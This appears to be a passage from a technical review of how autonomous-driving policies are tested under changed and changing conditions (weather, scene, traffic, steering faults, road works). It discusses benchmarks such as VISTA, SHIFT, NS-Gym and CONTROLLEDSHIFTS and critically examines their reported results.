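All the policies on pretrained features stayed above 85% success at k = 3, and all the others fell below 50%. The CNN and the plain ViT had succeeded every time in the training environment, so the first change caused most of their drop. The 16-frame ViT's success rate barely fell at the first change, but it had been only 61% in the training environment. Like the llama, snow and city streets probably appeared in the pretraining data, which helps to explain why the policies on pretrained features did better.

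BLIP-2 does only slightly better than CLIP, and its delay is so long that a seven-second episode would take nearly eight minutes to compute. The simulator presumably waited for each decision. If so, the success rates don't include the effect of the delay, as in *AutoAgent0*.

In *See Less, Drive Better*, Mallak, Aasi and colleagues (2026) reduced the delay by describing only a random half of the patches in each image. This made the policy 2.4 times faster and raised its average success in new environments from 84.2% to 90.4%, but each decision still took more than a second. Wang and colleagues ran a BLIP-2 policy on a real car at about three images per second. On a test track, it avoided 49 of 50 obstacles, which included cones, chairs and a toy house, while a policy without pretrained features avoided only four. A slow policy can therefore work on a test track, but it may not be safe in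 fast traffic.

### Which changes do the most harm

Averaged over policies, moving from rural to urban roads lowered success by 31.2%, and changing from day to night lowered it by nearly the same amount (within 0.2 points). Replacing cars with animals lowered it by 10.3%, and moderate rain by 6.9%. Among season changes, summer to autumn had the smallest effect (9.6%) and autumn to spring had the largest (84.6%).

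This ranking is less reliable than it looks because the averages come from different policies. All the rainy environments in the detailed results are urban, so rain is a single change only for a policy already trained on urban roads. The only such policy in those results, a ViT on BLIP-2 trained in three environments, succeeded in 93.1% of episodes in urban rain, 6.9 points short of a perfect score. The figure for rain may therefore describe one strong policy, while the figures for scene and time include weak ones. The largest seasonal drop has a similar problem, since the only autumn-trained policy that Mallak and Maalouf describe learned from a single recorded drive.

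Comparing environments within one policy is fairer. These are some results for the ViT on BLIP-2, trained only in the rural summer environment:

| Test environment | k | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rural, summer, dry, night, cars | 1 | 92.1% |
| Urban, summer, dry, day, cars | 1 | 60.6% |
| Rural, winter, snow, day, cars | 2 | 99.1% |
| Urban, summer, dry, night, cars | 2 | 84.8% |
| Urban, summer, rain, day, cars | 2 | 80.7% |
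| Rural, winter, snow, day, animals | 3 | 98.7% |
| Urban, summer, dry, night, animals | 3 | 86.0% |

This policy scored 8 points lower at night, one point lower in winter snow, and 39 points lower on urban roads by day. Image corruptions can imitate darkness and snow, at least crudely, but they cannot turn a rural road into an urban one, so a policy chosen for its robustness to corruptions could still do badly on urban roads. However, the same policy did much better on urban roads at night, so the daytime urban recording may have been unusually hard.

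### When changes combine

Two changes are additive if their combined drop equals the sum of their separate drops. The difference between the two measures the interaction:

interaction = drop(A and B) − drop(A) − drop(B)

For urban roads and nightfall, the average drops give 28.63 − 31.15 − 31.00 = −33.52 points. The negative result means that the changes partly cancel. In the companion study by Mallak, Aasi and colleagues, all five policies also did better on urban roads at night than under the harder of the two changes alone. For example, a convolutional network scored 30% on rural roads at night, 55% on urban roads by day, and 45% on urban roads at night.

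That network's combined drop could not have equaled the sum of its separate drops, because they add up to 115 points and a score can fall by at most 100. Multiplying the separate scores gives a fairer expectation of 0.30 × 0.55 = 16.5%, but the network still did far better than that.

Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting restores edges that a camera loses in the dark. That is plausible, but VISTA offers a more ordinary explanation, which is that the night-time recording may show an easier street than the daytime one. Four of the five policies in the companion study also did better on urban roads in rain than on dry ones, and rain is unlikely to make driving easier. Fail2Drive avoids this problem by using the same road in both halves of each pair.

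Other changes seem to compound when combined. For policies trained on spring days, a test on a summer night lowered success by 81.0%, far more than the average drops for season and time would predict. But every night recording in the detailed results is from summer, so nobody can measure how much night alone would lower the success of a policy trained in spring. The 31% average drop for nightfall is a poor substitute because it comes from policies with different training.

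Mallak and Maalouf interpret the rise in success rate between k = 2 and k = 3 for policies on pretrained features as an interaction, but the choice of environments explains it at least as well. For the ViT on BLIP-2, the tests at k = 1 and k = 2 each include a dry urban environment in daylight, with success rates of 60.6% and 63.6%, while the tests at k = 3 include none. Without those two environments, the average success rate falls from 96% at k = 1 to 92% at k = 2 and 90% at k = 3.

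### More driving or more varied driving

In Mallak and Maalouf's tests, the content of the training recordings mattered at least as much as their number. They report that the plain ViT's average success in new environments rose from 45.4% to 57.2% when the training data grew from 5 recorded drives to 14, but the 5 drives were in spring and the 14 were in summer. Five summer drives gave 52.4%, so the change of season accounts for 7 points of the gain and the extra drives for 4.8. A policy trained on one autumn drive reached 51.5%.

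They also recommend training in winter snow if developers expect only one factor to change. A policy trained that way succeeded in 98.0% of episodes at k = 1, compared with 65.5% for one trained in summer. But if both policies drove in the same 16 environments, the winter policy faced only one environment at k = 1, with animals instead of cars, while the summer policy also had to handle night and urban roads. At k = 2 the two policies were nearly equal, at 49.1% and 50.0%, so the recommendation has little support.

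The evidence for training on varied data is better, though modest. Adding rural night driving to the training data of the ViT on BLIP-2 raised its success rate on dry urban roads by day from 60.6% to 70.1%. Its success rate fell from 100% to 98.3% in the original environment and from 80.7% to 78.7% in urban rain.

### What a count of factors misses

The number of changed factors, k, is not a reliable measure of a test's difficulty, because some changes are harder to handle than others. On BLIP-2, the ViT almost never failed when winter, snow and animals were combined (k = 3), but it failed four times in ten on urban roads by day (k = 1). A developer who started with k = 1, expecting the easiest tests, would run the harder of these two first.

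The count also depends on how someone divides the environment into factors. A snowy winter day differs from a dry summer day in two factors here, but in only one if season and weather are combined as "road conditions". Splitting "scene" into buildings, junctions, parked cars and lane markings would raise k from one to four for a move from country to city, even though the roads would be the same.

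None of the five factors covers temporary layouts or traffic rules, which is a more serious gap for tests of changed roads. On a dry summer's day in the country, a lane closed by cones counts as k = 0, as does a pedestrian walking along the lane, an arrow board or a hidden stop sign. Urban and rural roads differ in layout, but the policy's task on both is to stay in the lane and avoid obstacles. A tester could add factors such as "lane open or closed" and "pedestrians on the pavement or in the lane", but VISTA would need suitable recordings or a way to add these features to existing ones.

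### Weights and pairs

One repair is to give each factor a weight equal to the drop it causes alone:

severity = sum of the weights of the factors that change

Severity is the sum of the weights of the factors that change. With weights of 31 for scene, 31 for time, 10 for agents and 7 for rain, urban roads at night have a severity of 62 and rain with animals has a severity of 17, although both tests change two factors (k = 2). The sum was too high for urban roads at night, where the measured drop was only 29 points, because it ignores interactions between factors.

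The weights also make the measure circular. If a tester derives severity from drops in performance, a finding that performance drops as severity rises is partly true by construction. The weights also depend on the policy. For the ViT on BLIP-2, urban roads would have a weight of 39 and night a weight of 8. Testers can reduce the circularity by estimating the weights from one group of policies and checking them on other policies and new combinations of factors. Even then, the weights would describe what is hard for today's policies and would go out of date as policies improve. A list of the drops for each factor avoids these problems and is often more useful than a single severity score.

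A different repair counts combinations. For policies with several training environments, Mallak and Maalouf's labels appear to count only levels that none of those environments contained. Suppose a policy has trained on rural days, rural nights and urban days. An urban night then counts as no change, although the policy has never met the two together. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, use a measure that would register it:

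share of new pairs = pairs in the test data but not in the training data / all pairs in the test data

Five factors make ten pairs. If the season, weather and agents are familiar, only the pair "urban, night" is new, so the share of new pairs is 1/10.

Cody and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, with a network trained only on upright ones. When they rotated the digits by 45 degrees, the network recognized 49% of the images whose pairs had all occurred in training and 18% of the others. But when they left out the one factor that depended on rotation, the measure was no longer related to the network's errors. Counting pairs therefore detects new combinations of known factors, but it can't make up for a missing factor such as lane closures.

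### Sorting recorded traffic

*CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, August 2026) covers some of the behaviour and road structure that the five factors leave out. It is an open-loop benchmark for trajectory predictors, which use a map and the recent positions of road users, but no camera images, to predict where those road users will go.

To create a shift, the researchers sort existing recordings instead of making new ones. A characterization function first describes each scenario, for example by counting its distracting road users. A splitting function then holds out the extreme cases. With 1,000 scenarios, the 150 with the most distracting road users would go into the test, and the models would train on the rest. The researchers applied this to about 45,000 scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in three ways:

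- BackgroundAgents holds out scenarios with the most road users that don't affect the car's behaviour, according to human annotators. It then removes those road users from the test scenarios.
- EgoSafeShift holds out scenarios with the highest scores for latent danger to the car, such as several vehicles about to cross its path.
- Environments turns each road map into a network of connected points, groups similar networks, and holds out the most distinct groups.

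This table compares results on held-out and familiar scenarios, averaged over five predictors. The final error is the distance between the true endpoint and the nearest of six predicted endpoints. A collision means a predicted path came within 25 cm of another road user's real path.

| Held-out scenarios | Final error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, as a control | +0.6% | −0.2% |
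| BackgroundAgents | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| EgoSafeShift | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| Environments | +13.0% | −5.4% |

EgoSafeShift produced the smallest rise in error of the three shifts but the only rise in collisions, so a tester who looked only at distances would miss its main effect. The fall in collisions under BackgroundAgents is not clear evidence of safer driving, because removing road users leaves fewer to hit. The held-out roads in Environments are mostly straight corridors with few crossings and are simpler than the training roads, so unfamiliar roads can evidently cause errors even when they are simple.

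BackgroundAgents changes two things at once: its test scenarios are unusually crowded, and some of their road users have been removed. Naive, one of the five predictors, uses only the car's own past movement, so the removal can't have affected it. Its final error still rose by 12.3%, so the crowded scenarios must have been harder even before the removal. This probably also explains part of the other predictors' larger increases, of 21% to 27%. Testing the same scenarios with nobody removed would show how much.

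Navarro and colleagues summarize robustness in two scores, both based on a ratio:

ratio = reference error / predictor's error

Quality is measured relative to Naive, and stability relative to the same kind of predictor trained and tested on a random split. On the held-out roads, a predictor called Wayformer had a final error of 2.93 metres and Naive had one of 7.68 metres, a quality ratio of 2.62. Wayformer's error on the random split was 2.33 metres, a stability ratio of 0.79. The full scores combine such ratios over familiar and held-out scenarios and five measures of error.

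Averaged over the three shifts, Wayformer had the best quality score, 2.80, but Naive had the best stability score, 1.03. As with the small drops of Orion and TCP on Fail2Drive, good stability means little if the quality is poor. Naive's stability in Environments was 1.19, so it did better with the shift than without. The shifted scenarios must have been easier for it, because it doesn't use the map and so the improvement can't come from robustness to new roads. Choosing a reference is a problem like choosing weights, and Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they have no fully satisfactory choice. They also trained each predictor only once per split, so small differences in the scores could be chance.

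Each of the three shifts uses a single cutoff, but the method could also vary severity. Holding out the top 30%, 15% and 5% of scenarios for latent danger would show whether errors rise steadily or suddenly. Combining shifts would be harder. The test sets for distraction and danger overlap by only 1%, so roughly 130 of the 45,000 scenarios are extreme in both ways, compared with about 1,000 if the two sets were independent. A tester who wanted many scenes that are both crowded and dangerous would have to record or simulate more.

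## Varying how fast the environment changes

Mallak and Maalouf kept the weather, light and traffic the same throughout each drive. A real drive can start in sunshine and end in fog, and a road crew can close a lane while a car is on its way there. To test such changes, a tester has to decide what they are, when they happen and how quickly.

### Change during a drive

Researchers often model driving as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and the agent receives a reward r, a number that measures how well it is doing. A car usually gets only an observation o of the state, such as a camera image. Three sets of probabilities describe how such a world behaves:

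- p(s′ | s, a) gives the chance of each next state. Ice changes these probabilities because braking no longer has the same effect.
- p(o | s) gives the chance of each observation. Mud building up on a lens changes these.
- p(r | s, a, s′) gives the chance of each reward. If a lower speed limit applies after 10 p.m., driving at 50 km/h may start to earn a penalty.

The process is stationary if all three stay the same over time. It is non-stationary if at least one depends on the time step t, for example if p_t(s′ | s, a) is different at t = 100 and t = 500.

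A process can be stationary even when things in it move, as long as the rule for how they move stays the same. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) give the example of obstacles that move one cell at every step. If the obstacles started to move two cells at a time, the rule would change and the process would be non-stationary. By the same reasoning, ordinary traffic can be stationary even though every car is moving.

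The answer also depends on what counts as part of the state. If the state includes the road's temperature, and fixed physical laws determine when ice forms, the process is stationary. It still seems non-stationary to a car that assumes constant grip. Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *NS-Gym*, therefore list the changing quantities separately, as parameters θ:

next state drawn from P(s′ | s, a, θ_t), with θ_{t+1} = f(θ_t, t)

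For a car, the quantity θ could be the road's grip, and the rule f could lower it by 1% every minute. Readers of the benchmark can then tell what changes and how.

Non-stationarity and novelty are independent of each other:

| | Conditions stay the same during the drive | Conditions change during the drive |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar to the car | A dry commute | Rain that comes and goes, for a car trained in both wet and dry weather |
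| Novel to the car | A foreign city with unfamiliar signs | A crew closes a lane ahead of a car that has never met a closure |

A change between familiar conditions can still cause trouble. A car may drive well on both dry and wet roads but enter a bend too fast because rain has only just started. A test with one dry drive and one wet drive would miss this failure.

### The dials a tester can turn

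A benchmark can vary at least five things about a change. With fog as the example, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the thickest the simulator allows), they are:

| Dial | Possible settings |
|---|---|
| Size | The fog reaches 0.2 or 0.6 |
| Speed | It takes 500 frames or 50 to get there |
| Number of changes | It thickens once in a drive or five times |
| Recurrence | It clears and returns, or every change brings a condition the car has not yet met |
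| Notification | The car gets no message, a warning, or the exact density |

NS-Gym, a free software toolkit, has settings for all of these. It adds change to existing test environments for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. A "scheduler" sets when a parameter changes, which can be at every step, at chosen steps, periodically or at random. An "update function" determines how it changes, for example by a random walk or with a cap on the change per step. In one of Keplinger and colleagues' examples, an agent balances a pole on a cart while the pole's mass grows by 0.1 at every step and gravity takes a random step every third step. Because the scheduler and update function are separate, a tester can make the same random walk ten times as frequent.

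The agent can be notified of changes at three levels. At the lowest level, it learns only that a parameter has changed. At the next level, it also learns the size of the change. The agent can also receive a model of the environment to plan with. This model is up to date if the agent knows the size of the change. Otherwise, it describes the original environment. The model never includes future changes.

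The notification setting matters when comparing results, because an agent's score when it knows the environment's new values is weak evidence of how it would perform without them. An agent that knows the road has become 30% more slippery has to choose a new speed, while one without that information must first detect that something has changed. Keplinger and colleagues list eleven earlier models of changing environments, and the agent knows the new values in only two of them.

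NS-Gym's environments are classic control problems, small grid worlds and simulated robot bodies. None of them simulates a road, so NS-Gym is useful to driving research for its design.

### Adding up the changes

Size and speed describe a single change, but a tester can describe a whole sequence by adding up the changes between successive steps. In *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) call the limit on this sum a variation budget, which they introduced a year earlier.

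Their setting is the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses one of K slot machines with unknown average payouts. Here the averages can change between rounds. If μ_k(t) is the average payout of machine k in round t, then over T rounds:

sum over t of max over k of |μ_k(t+1) − μ_k(t)| ≤ V

The budget, V, limits the total change in the machines' average rewards over the game. Only the largest change in each round counts, so if one machine's average moves by 0.1 and another's by 0.3, the round uses up 0.3. The budget doesn't restrict when the changes happen. Besbes and colleagues show one example that spreads a budget of 3 over the whole game and another that uses it all in the first third.

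They then prove how much such changes must cost. Regret here is the gap between the gambler's expected winnings and those of someone who always knows the best machine. In the worst case, for budgets that are neither extremely small nor extremely large, no strategy can keep regret below

C × (K × V)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

where C is a constant. Dividing by T gives the loss per round, which is proportional to the cube root of K × V / T. Eight times as much variation over the same number of rounds therefore doubles the unavoidable loss per round. If V grows in proportion to T, the loss per round never shrinks, however long the game lasts.

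It is hard to decide how much past data to use, because old observations make an estimate less noisy but may describe averages that no longer apply. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) shows that three simple ways of forgetting all achieve the best possible order of regret: restarting at regular intervals, using only a recent window of observations, and giving older observations less weight. Keplinger and colleagues list a 2020 reinforcement learning model by Cheung and colleagues in which rewards and transitions can each change at every step, within limits.

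A tester can apply the same sum to a simulator setting such as fog. These four schedules show what the total captures and what it misses:

| Schedule | Thickest fog | Total variation | Largest change per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0 to 0.6 over 500 frames | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0012 |
| Rises from 0 to 0.6 over 50 frames | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.012 |
| Rises to 0.6 and clears again, three times, with 50 frames each way | 0.6 | 3.6 | 0.012 |
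| Flickers between 0.30 and 0.31 for 360 frames | 0.31 | 3.6 | 0.01 |

The first two schedules have the same total, but the second is ten times as fast. At ten frames per second, its fog thickens over 5 seconds instead of 50. Each full cycle in the third schedule adds 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so its three cycles total 3.6. The flicker has the same total, although nobody in the car would notice it. A useful report therefore gives the range and the largest change per frame along with the total.

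The bandit theorem doesn't apply directly to these fog totals. It limits changes in average reward, and a large change in fog may have little effect on reward on an empty straight road. A gambler's choice also doesn't affect which machines are available next, whereas a car that brakes late ends up in a different place. The way of counting does carry over to driving, and perhaps so does the warning about how much old experience to trust.

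### Slow and fast weather in SHIFT

Most driving datasets consist of short recordings with nearly constant conditions. Sun, Segu and colleagues (2022) used CARLA to create *SHIFT*, a synthetic dataset that includes 600 sequences in which day turns to night, or a clear sky becomes overcast, rainy or foggy, and then the original conditions return. They describe it as the first driving dataset with realistic continuous shifts.

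The sequences come in a base length and in versions 10 and 100 times as long. Each makes the same journey from one condition to another and back, so a longer sequence has a slower change. The paper gives two different sets of figures:

| | Base length | Number at 1×, 10× and 100× | Longest sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | 40 seconds | 500, 80 and 20 | about 67 minutes |
| Appendix | 20 seconds | 300, 120 and 30 | about 33 minutes |

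The appendix adds 150 short sequences in which several conditions change together. The appendix's figures are probably the right ones, because the paper elsewhere gives 33 minutes as the maximum length.

On these figures, the shortest sequences go from clear air to a fog density of 0.9 in about 10 seconds, and the longest take nearly 17 minutes. The fog thickens twice as fast in the first fifth of a sequence, when its density reaches 0.3, as it does in the rest. The sky clouds over at the same time, so "fog" here combines both changes.

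Sun and colleagues used the three lengths to study test-time adaptation, in which a network keeps learning from unlabeled images while in use. Their method, TENT, adjusts the network slightly after every frame to make its predictions more confident. They applied it to a segmentation network trained on clear days. Its average IoU, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 83.6 on clear days and 42.8 at night.

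The best learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was lower for slow changes than for fast ones. This fits the bandit results, where the right amount of forgetting also depends on how much the world varies. However, a sequence with a change 100 times as slow also has 100 times as many frames, and TENT adjusts the network after each one. A high rate might therefore do harm in the long sequences because of the number of adjustments, not the speed of the change. To separate the two effects, a tester could make all sequences equally long and let the fog thicken quickly in some and slowly in others.

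As conditions moved towards night, adapting made the network better at night scenes but worse at daytime ones, and it did not regain its original accuracy when daylight returned. The learning rate that gave the best results at night caused the largest drop in daytime accuracy. A one-way test from day to night would have shown only the improvement, which is a good reason to include a return to earlier conditions.

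Gradual change can also help a network to learn. In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues adapted the network either directly to the final condition or through a series of intermediate ones:

| Change | No adaptation | Direct | Through intermediate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day to night | 42.8 | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| Clear to rain | 54.6 | 61.0 | 64.9 |
| Clear to fog | 62.4 | 59.1 | 57.3 |

The intermediate steps helped at night and in rain. In fog, both kinds of adaptation made the network worse, especially the kind with intermediate steps.

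### Adaptation that helps on corrupted images

A later study on SHIFT bears on whether altered images can stand in for altered roads. Sójka, Twardowski and colleagues (2023), in *AR-TTA*, trained an image classifier on SHIFT's clear daytime scenes and tested it on about 381,000 images from 14 combinations of weather and time of day. They compared a frozen network, which never changes, with several that adapt. They ran the same methods on CLAD-C, a series of real driving images in the order in which cameras recorded them, and on CIFAR10C, a set of small photographs with common corruptions. These are the accuracies:

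| Method | Corrupted photographs | Real driving images | SHIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 56.5% | 81.3% | 93.5% |
| TENT | 76.7% | 71.5% | 82.7% |
| CoTTA | 75.7% | 72.6% | 77.4% |
| RMT | 83.1% | 75.3% | 95.9% |
| AR-TTA | 78.8% | 83.7% | 94.8% |

TENT and CoTTA gained about 20 points on the corrupted photographs but lost 9 to 16 points on both driving sets. A developer who had chosen them for their results on corruptions would have made the car's perception worse. AR-TTA, the researchers' own method, mixes new images with 2,000 stored training examples to limit forgetting, and it improved on the frozen network in all three tests. RMT did slightly better than AR-TTA on SHIFT, but it needs the whole training set.

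Much of the loss in accuracy came from replacing the averages that these networks use to rescale their internal signals. The averages originally come from the training data, but most adaptation methods recalculate them from the latest batch, which here had only ten images. Ten successive images from a drive are often similar, so their averages don't represent driving in general well. Recalculating the averages, with no other adaptation, lowered accuracy on SHIFT from 93.5% to 85.1%.

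The kind of change may be only part of the explanation. The frozen network was already right 93.5% of the time on SHIFT, so adaptation could improve its accuracy only slightly but could reduce it a lot, while on the corrupted photographs there was plenty of room to improve. This probably also explains why TENT helped Sun and colleagues' network, which did very badly at night. The comparison gives one average over all 14 conditions, so it doesn't show whether fast changes did more harm than slow ones.

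SHIFT's sequences are recordings, so none of these results comes from a closed-loop test.

### Four levels of changing traffic

In *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) had the system drive in four tasks in highway-env, a driving simulator for reinforcement learning. He ran each task at four levels of non-stationarity (stationary, mild, average and high), which differ in traffic density and in how nearby vehicles interact.

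A learned driving policy drove either alone or with a "shield", a program that checks each action before the car carries it out. The shield starts with a budget for risk, which the car uses up by getting too close to other vehicles or, on the racetrack, to the edge of the road. Its basic limit on the risk of the next action is

limit = remaining budget / remaining steps

With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the limit starts at 0.1 per step. If the car has used 8 of the 10 by the halfway point, the limit falls to 2 / 50 = 0.04. The shield lowers the limit further when traffic is dense or when traffic density has just changed sharply. If an action exceeds the limit, the shield replaces that action with a safer one.

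These are the collision rates without the shield, followed by the average with it:

| Task | Stationary | Mild | Average | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 10.0% | 12.3% | 19.9% | 2.5% |
| Motorway | 5.0% | 9.3% | 9.9% | 10.0% |
| Junction | 8.0% | 4.2% | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| Racetrack | 7.0% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 18.7% |
| Average, no shield | 7.5% | 7.4% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| Average, with shield | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 1.0% |

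The shield reduced collisions at every level, from 8.2% to 0.7% overall. Without the shield, higher levels were not always harder. Collisions rose steadily from the stationary level to the high level only in the motorway task. The junction was safest at the high level, and merging had an eighth as many collisions at that level as at the average level.

One possible reason is that dense traffic also slows everyone down. This is hard to check because the paper gives no numbers for the four levels and refers readers to configuration files in a code repository. It doesn't specify how much or how quickly the density changes, or whether it changes during a drive. "High" could mean frequent changes or a different but constant kind of traffic.

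The reported uncertainty is also doubtful. The standard deviations are nearly the same for the collision rate, the distance to other vehicles, and a measure of risk, which is very unlikely for three different quantities. The large benefit of the shield may well be real, but the differences between levels are weak evidence about the effects of non-stationarity.

### A sudden change in the steering

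The car itself can also change. Lemmel, Resch and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving via Real-Time Recurrent RL*, added a fixed offset to the steering partway through a run, so the car turned slightly even when the policy steered straight ahead, much as it would with a bent linkage. Their method updates the policy after every step, using a reward for staying near the centre of the track or the line on the floor.

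In a simulated racing game, the offset was 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) and began after 10,000 steps, or ten laps. The table gives the average rewards for three types of network:

| Network | Before the offset | With the offset | With the offset, after more learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LrcSSM | −363 | −391 | −88 |
| LRU | 181 | −290 | −116 |
| CT-RNN | −230 | −423 | 143 |

All three improved with more learning. Two of them ended up better than before the steering offset, so part of the gain must have come from ordinary practice rather than adaptation to the offset. The results also varied widely between runs: the CT-RNN's final result of 143 had a standard deviation of about 500.

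The researchers repeated the test on a real vehicle, a model car at one-tenth scale that followed a line on a laboratory floor. Here the offset was 0.1 radians, about 19% of the steering range, and began after 100 seconds. In one of three trials, sunlight also fell into the room:

| Change | Last lap before | First full lap after | Best lap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 1,901 | −4,854 | −1,708 |
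| Steering | 2,418 | −2,376 | −1,064 |
| Steering and sunlight | 1,779 | −1,307 | −938 |

On its best laps, the car recovered 47%, 27% and 12% of the reward it had lost, and all three rewards stayed negative. These figures contradict Lemmel and colleagues' own statement that the rewards returned to levels comparable to the initial ones. The trials also had no car with a frozen policy for comparison, and a human operator took over whenever the model car strayed too far. The trials show that a small, sudden change can ruin a policy that was driving well, but they are poor evidence that the policy can recover within a few laps.

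On the five dials, this test has one size of change in each setting, the fastest possible speed, a single change, no recurrence and no notification. Corrupting the images could not reproduce the fault, because the camera worked normally and the problem was in how the wheels responded to each command.

### Changing one part of the process

The steering test and thickening fog change different parts of the decision process. Wibowo and colleagues compare such changes within a single environment. They divide the process into five components: the three sets of probabilities described earlier, the starting state, and the way hardware or software turns a policy into actions. In their experiment, an agent moves through a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles to reach a goal. One component changes after 250 of the 400 training episodes, and the agent continues to learn.

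The table shows the effect on DQN, one of the three learning methods tested. The last column is a rough estimate of how much lower DQN's success rate was over the final 150 episodes than in a run without any change. It is calculated from the reported averages for all 400 episodes. The driving examples were added for this report.

| Component | Change in the grid | Driving example | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
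| Observation | The agent's view shifts by one cell in both directions | A knock turns the camera slightly | 55 points |
| Starting state | The agent starts on the right instead of at the bottom | Trips begin at a new depot | 44 points |
| Reward | Moving costs more, hitting an obstacle costs less, and reaching the goal earns less | A lower speed limit applies | 25 points |
| Transitions | The obstacles start to move | Ice lengthens the stopping distance | 19 points |
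| Implementation | The agent chooses from rounded values | A software update makes commands coarser | 13 points |

How much each change hurt performance depended on which of the three learning methods was used. The shifted view caused sharp drops for DQN and A2C, but only a small decline for PPO, which soon recovered. When the obstacles started to move, DQN recovered almost completely, but the movement hurt PPO more than any other change did. Someone who tested only the shifted view would have picked PPO, a bad choice for a world with moving obstacles.

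A grid world is very different from a road, and there were only five runs per condition. The sizes of the changes are also hard to compare, because there is no known way to tell how large a shift in the view is equivalent to moving obstacles. But the exact figures don't affect the main point, which is that anyone who claims a system is "robust to non-stationarity" should say which component changed.

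Wibowo and colleagues find a similar pattern in CARLA results from RL-ViGen, an earlier benchmark of reinforcement learning from images, in which the environment changed between training and testing, not during a drive. A method called SVEA had the highest reward, 98, under mild changes of weather and light, but only 3.3 on unfamiliar road layouts. DrQ had the lowest reward under the mild changes, 32, and the highest on the new layouts, 16. All seven methods did badly on the new layouts, so their order there could partly be chance, but good results in changed weather clearly did not carry over to changed roads.

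### Road works on a schedule

None of these tests changes the road layout over time, but the same dials would work for road works. The following example is invented. A street has two lanes in each direction, and a crew closes one of the two northbound lanes on one of three schedules:

- Long closure: the right-hand lane is closed from 6 a.m. on Monday to 6 a.m. on Saturday.
- Night work: the right-hand lane is closed from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. every night, as it was the week before.
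- Alternating closure: one lane is closed from 6 a.m. on Monday to 6 a.m. on Saturday, but the crew switches to the other lane at 6 a.m. each day from Tuesday to Friday.

Suppose the car's map records the current layout at midnight and then stays the same for 24 hours:

| Schedule | Layout changes per week | Hours with a lane closed | Hours in which the map shows a closed lane as open |
|---|---|---|---|
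| Long closure | 2 | 120 | 18 |
| Night work | 14 | 56 | 0 |
| Alternating closure | 6 | 120 | 90 |

The night work has the most layout changes, but the map never directs the car towards a closed lane. The map is wrong for 16 hours a day, but only because it shows an open lane as closed, which delays the car without making it less safe. The alternating closure is the most dangerous, because after each switch the map shows a closed lane as open until midnight. It has as many closed hours as the long closure, so a benchmark that counted only those hours would treat the two as equal.

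The number of changes is therefore no better a measure of difficulty than the number of changed factors. Difficulty here depends on the timing of the changes relative to how often the car updates its map. A car that relied only on its cameras would avoid this map problem, but it would have to recognize the closure on every trip. A tester could give both cars the same three schedules and also vary the notification, for example by sending the new layout to the car an hour before each change.

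### What driving tests can vary so far

The driving tests described so far cover only some of the dials:

| Test | Size | Speed | Number and recurrence | Notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT | Continuous scales for weather, light and traffic | Three speeds | One change and a return | Not varied |
| highway-env levels | Four named levels | Not stated | Not stated | Not varied |
| Steering offset | One value in each setting | Sudden only | One change, no return | None |
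| Fail2Drive | One targeted difference per pair | Not varied | No scheduled changes | None |

These tests cover the size of changes best, at least for weather and light. Only SHIFT deliberately varies how fast the environment changes, and it uses recordings. None of the tests varies how the car learns of a change, although a real car may learn about road works from a map update, from a warning sign or only when it reaches the cones. None schedules changes to road layout or traffic rules either.

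The technical obstacles look modest. Sun and colleagues already updated CARLA's weather at every frame, and Fail2Drive's toolbox works in the same simulator. A first closed-loop test of the speed of change could run a car along one route several times, with fog rising to 0.6 over 5, 50 or 500 seconds. Every drive should include the same amount of time in thick fog, so that the drive with the slowest change doesn't also have the least fog.

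For a lane closure, the speed of the change could mean how late the cones appear. They could appear when the car is 300 metres away in one drive, 100 metres in another and 50 metres in a third. At 50 km/h, that leaves the car about 22, 7 and 4 seconds. A car that passes only the first drive can handle a closed lane but needs a long time to respond, which a test with the cones in place from the start might never reveal.

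## Measuring detection, recovery and adaptation

A car that responds slowly to a closed lane may be slow to notice the cones, or it may notice them at once and not know what to do. To tell such problems apart, testers need separate scores for at least four abilities:

| Ability | What the car does at a coned-off lane | What it may still fail to do |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the change | Registers that the lane ahead is not as expected | Slow down |
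| Staying safe at once | Stops before the cones | Get past them |
| Regaining performance | Merges into the open lane and continues its route | Do any better at tomorrow's closure |
| Learning from the experience | Merges early at the next closure | Drive as well as before on ordinary roads |

Detection, recovery and adaptation don't always depend on one another. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) points out that an agent can adapt to a novelty without explicitly detecting it.

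Goel and colleagues measured detection and task success separately in Polycraft, a game based on Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials to build a pogo stick. When a fixed relationship in the game changed, such as where traders appear, their basic agent correctly detected the change in 96.3% of trials but completed only 48.4% of its tasks. When another character started to behave differently, the agent detected the change in only 61.1% of trials but completed 94.4% of its tasks. Someone looking only at the detection rates would have misjudged which change disrupted the agent's tasks more.

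### CARNOVEL's tasks and planner

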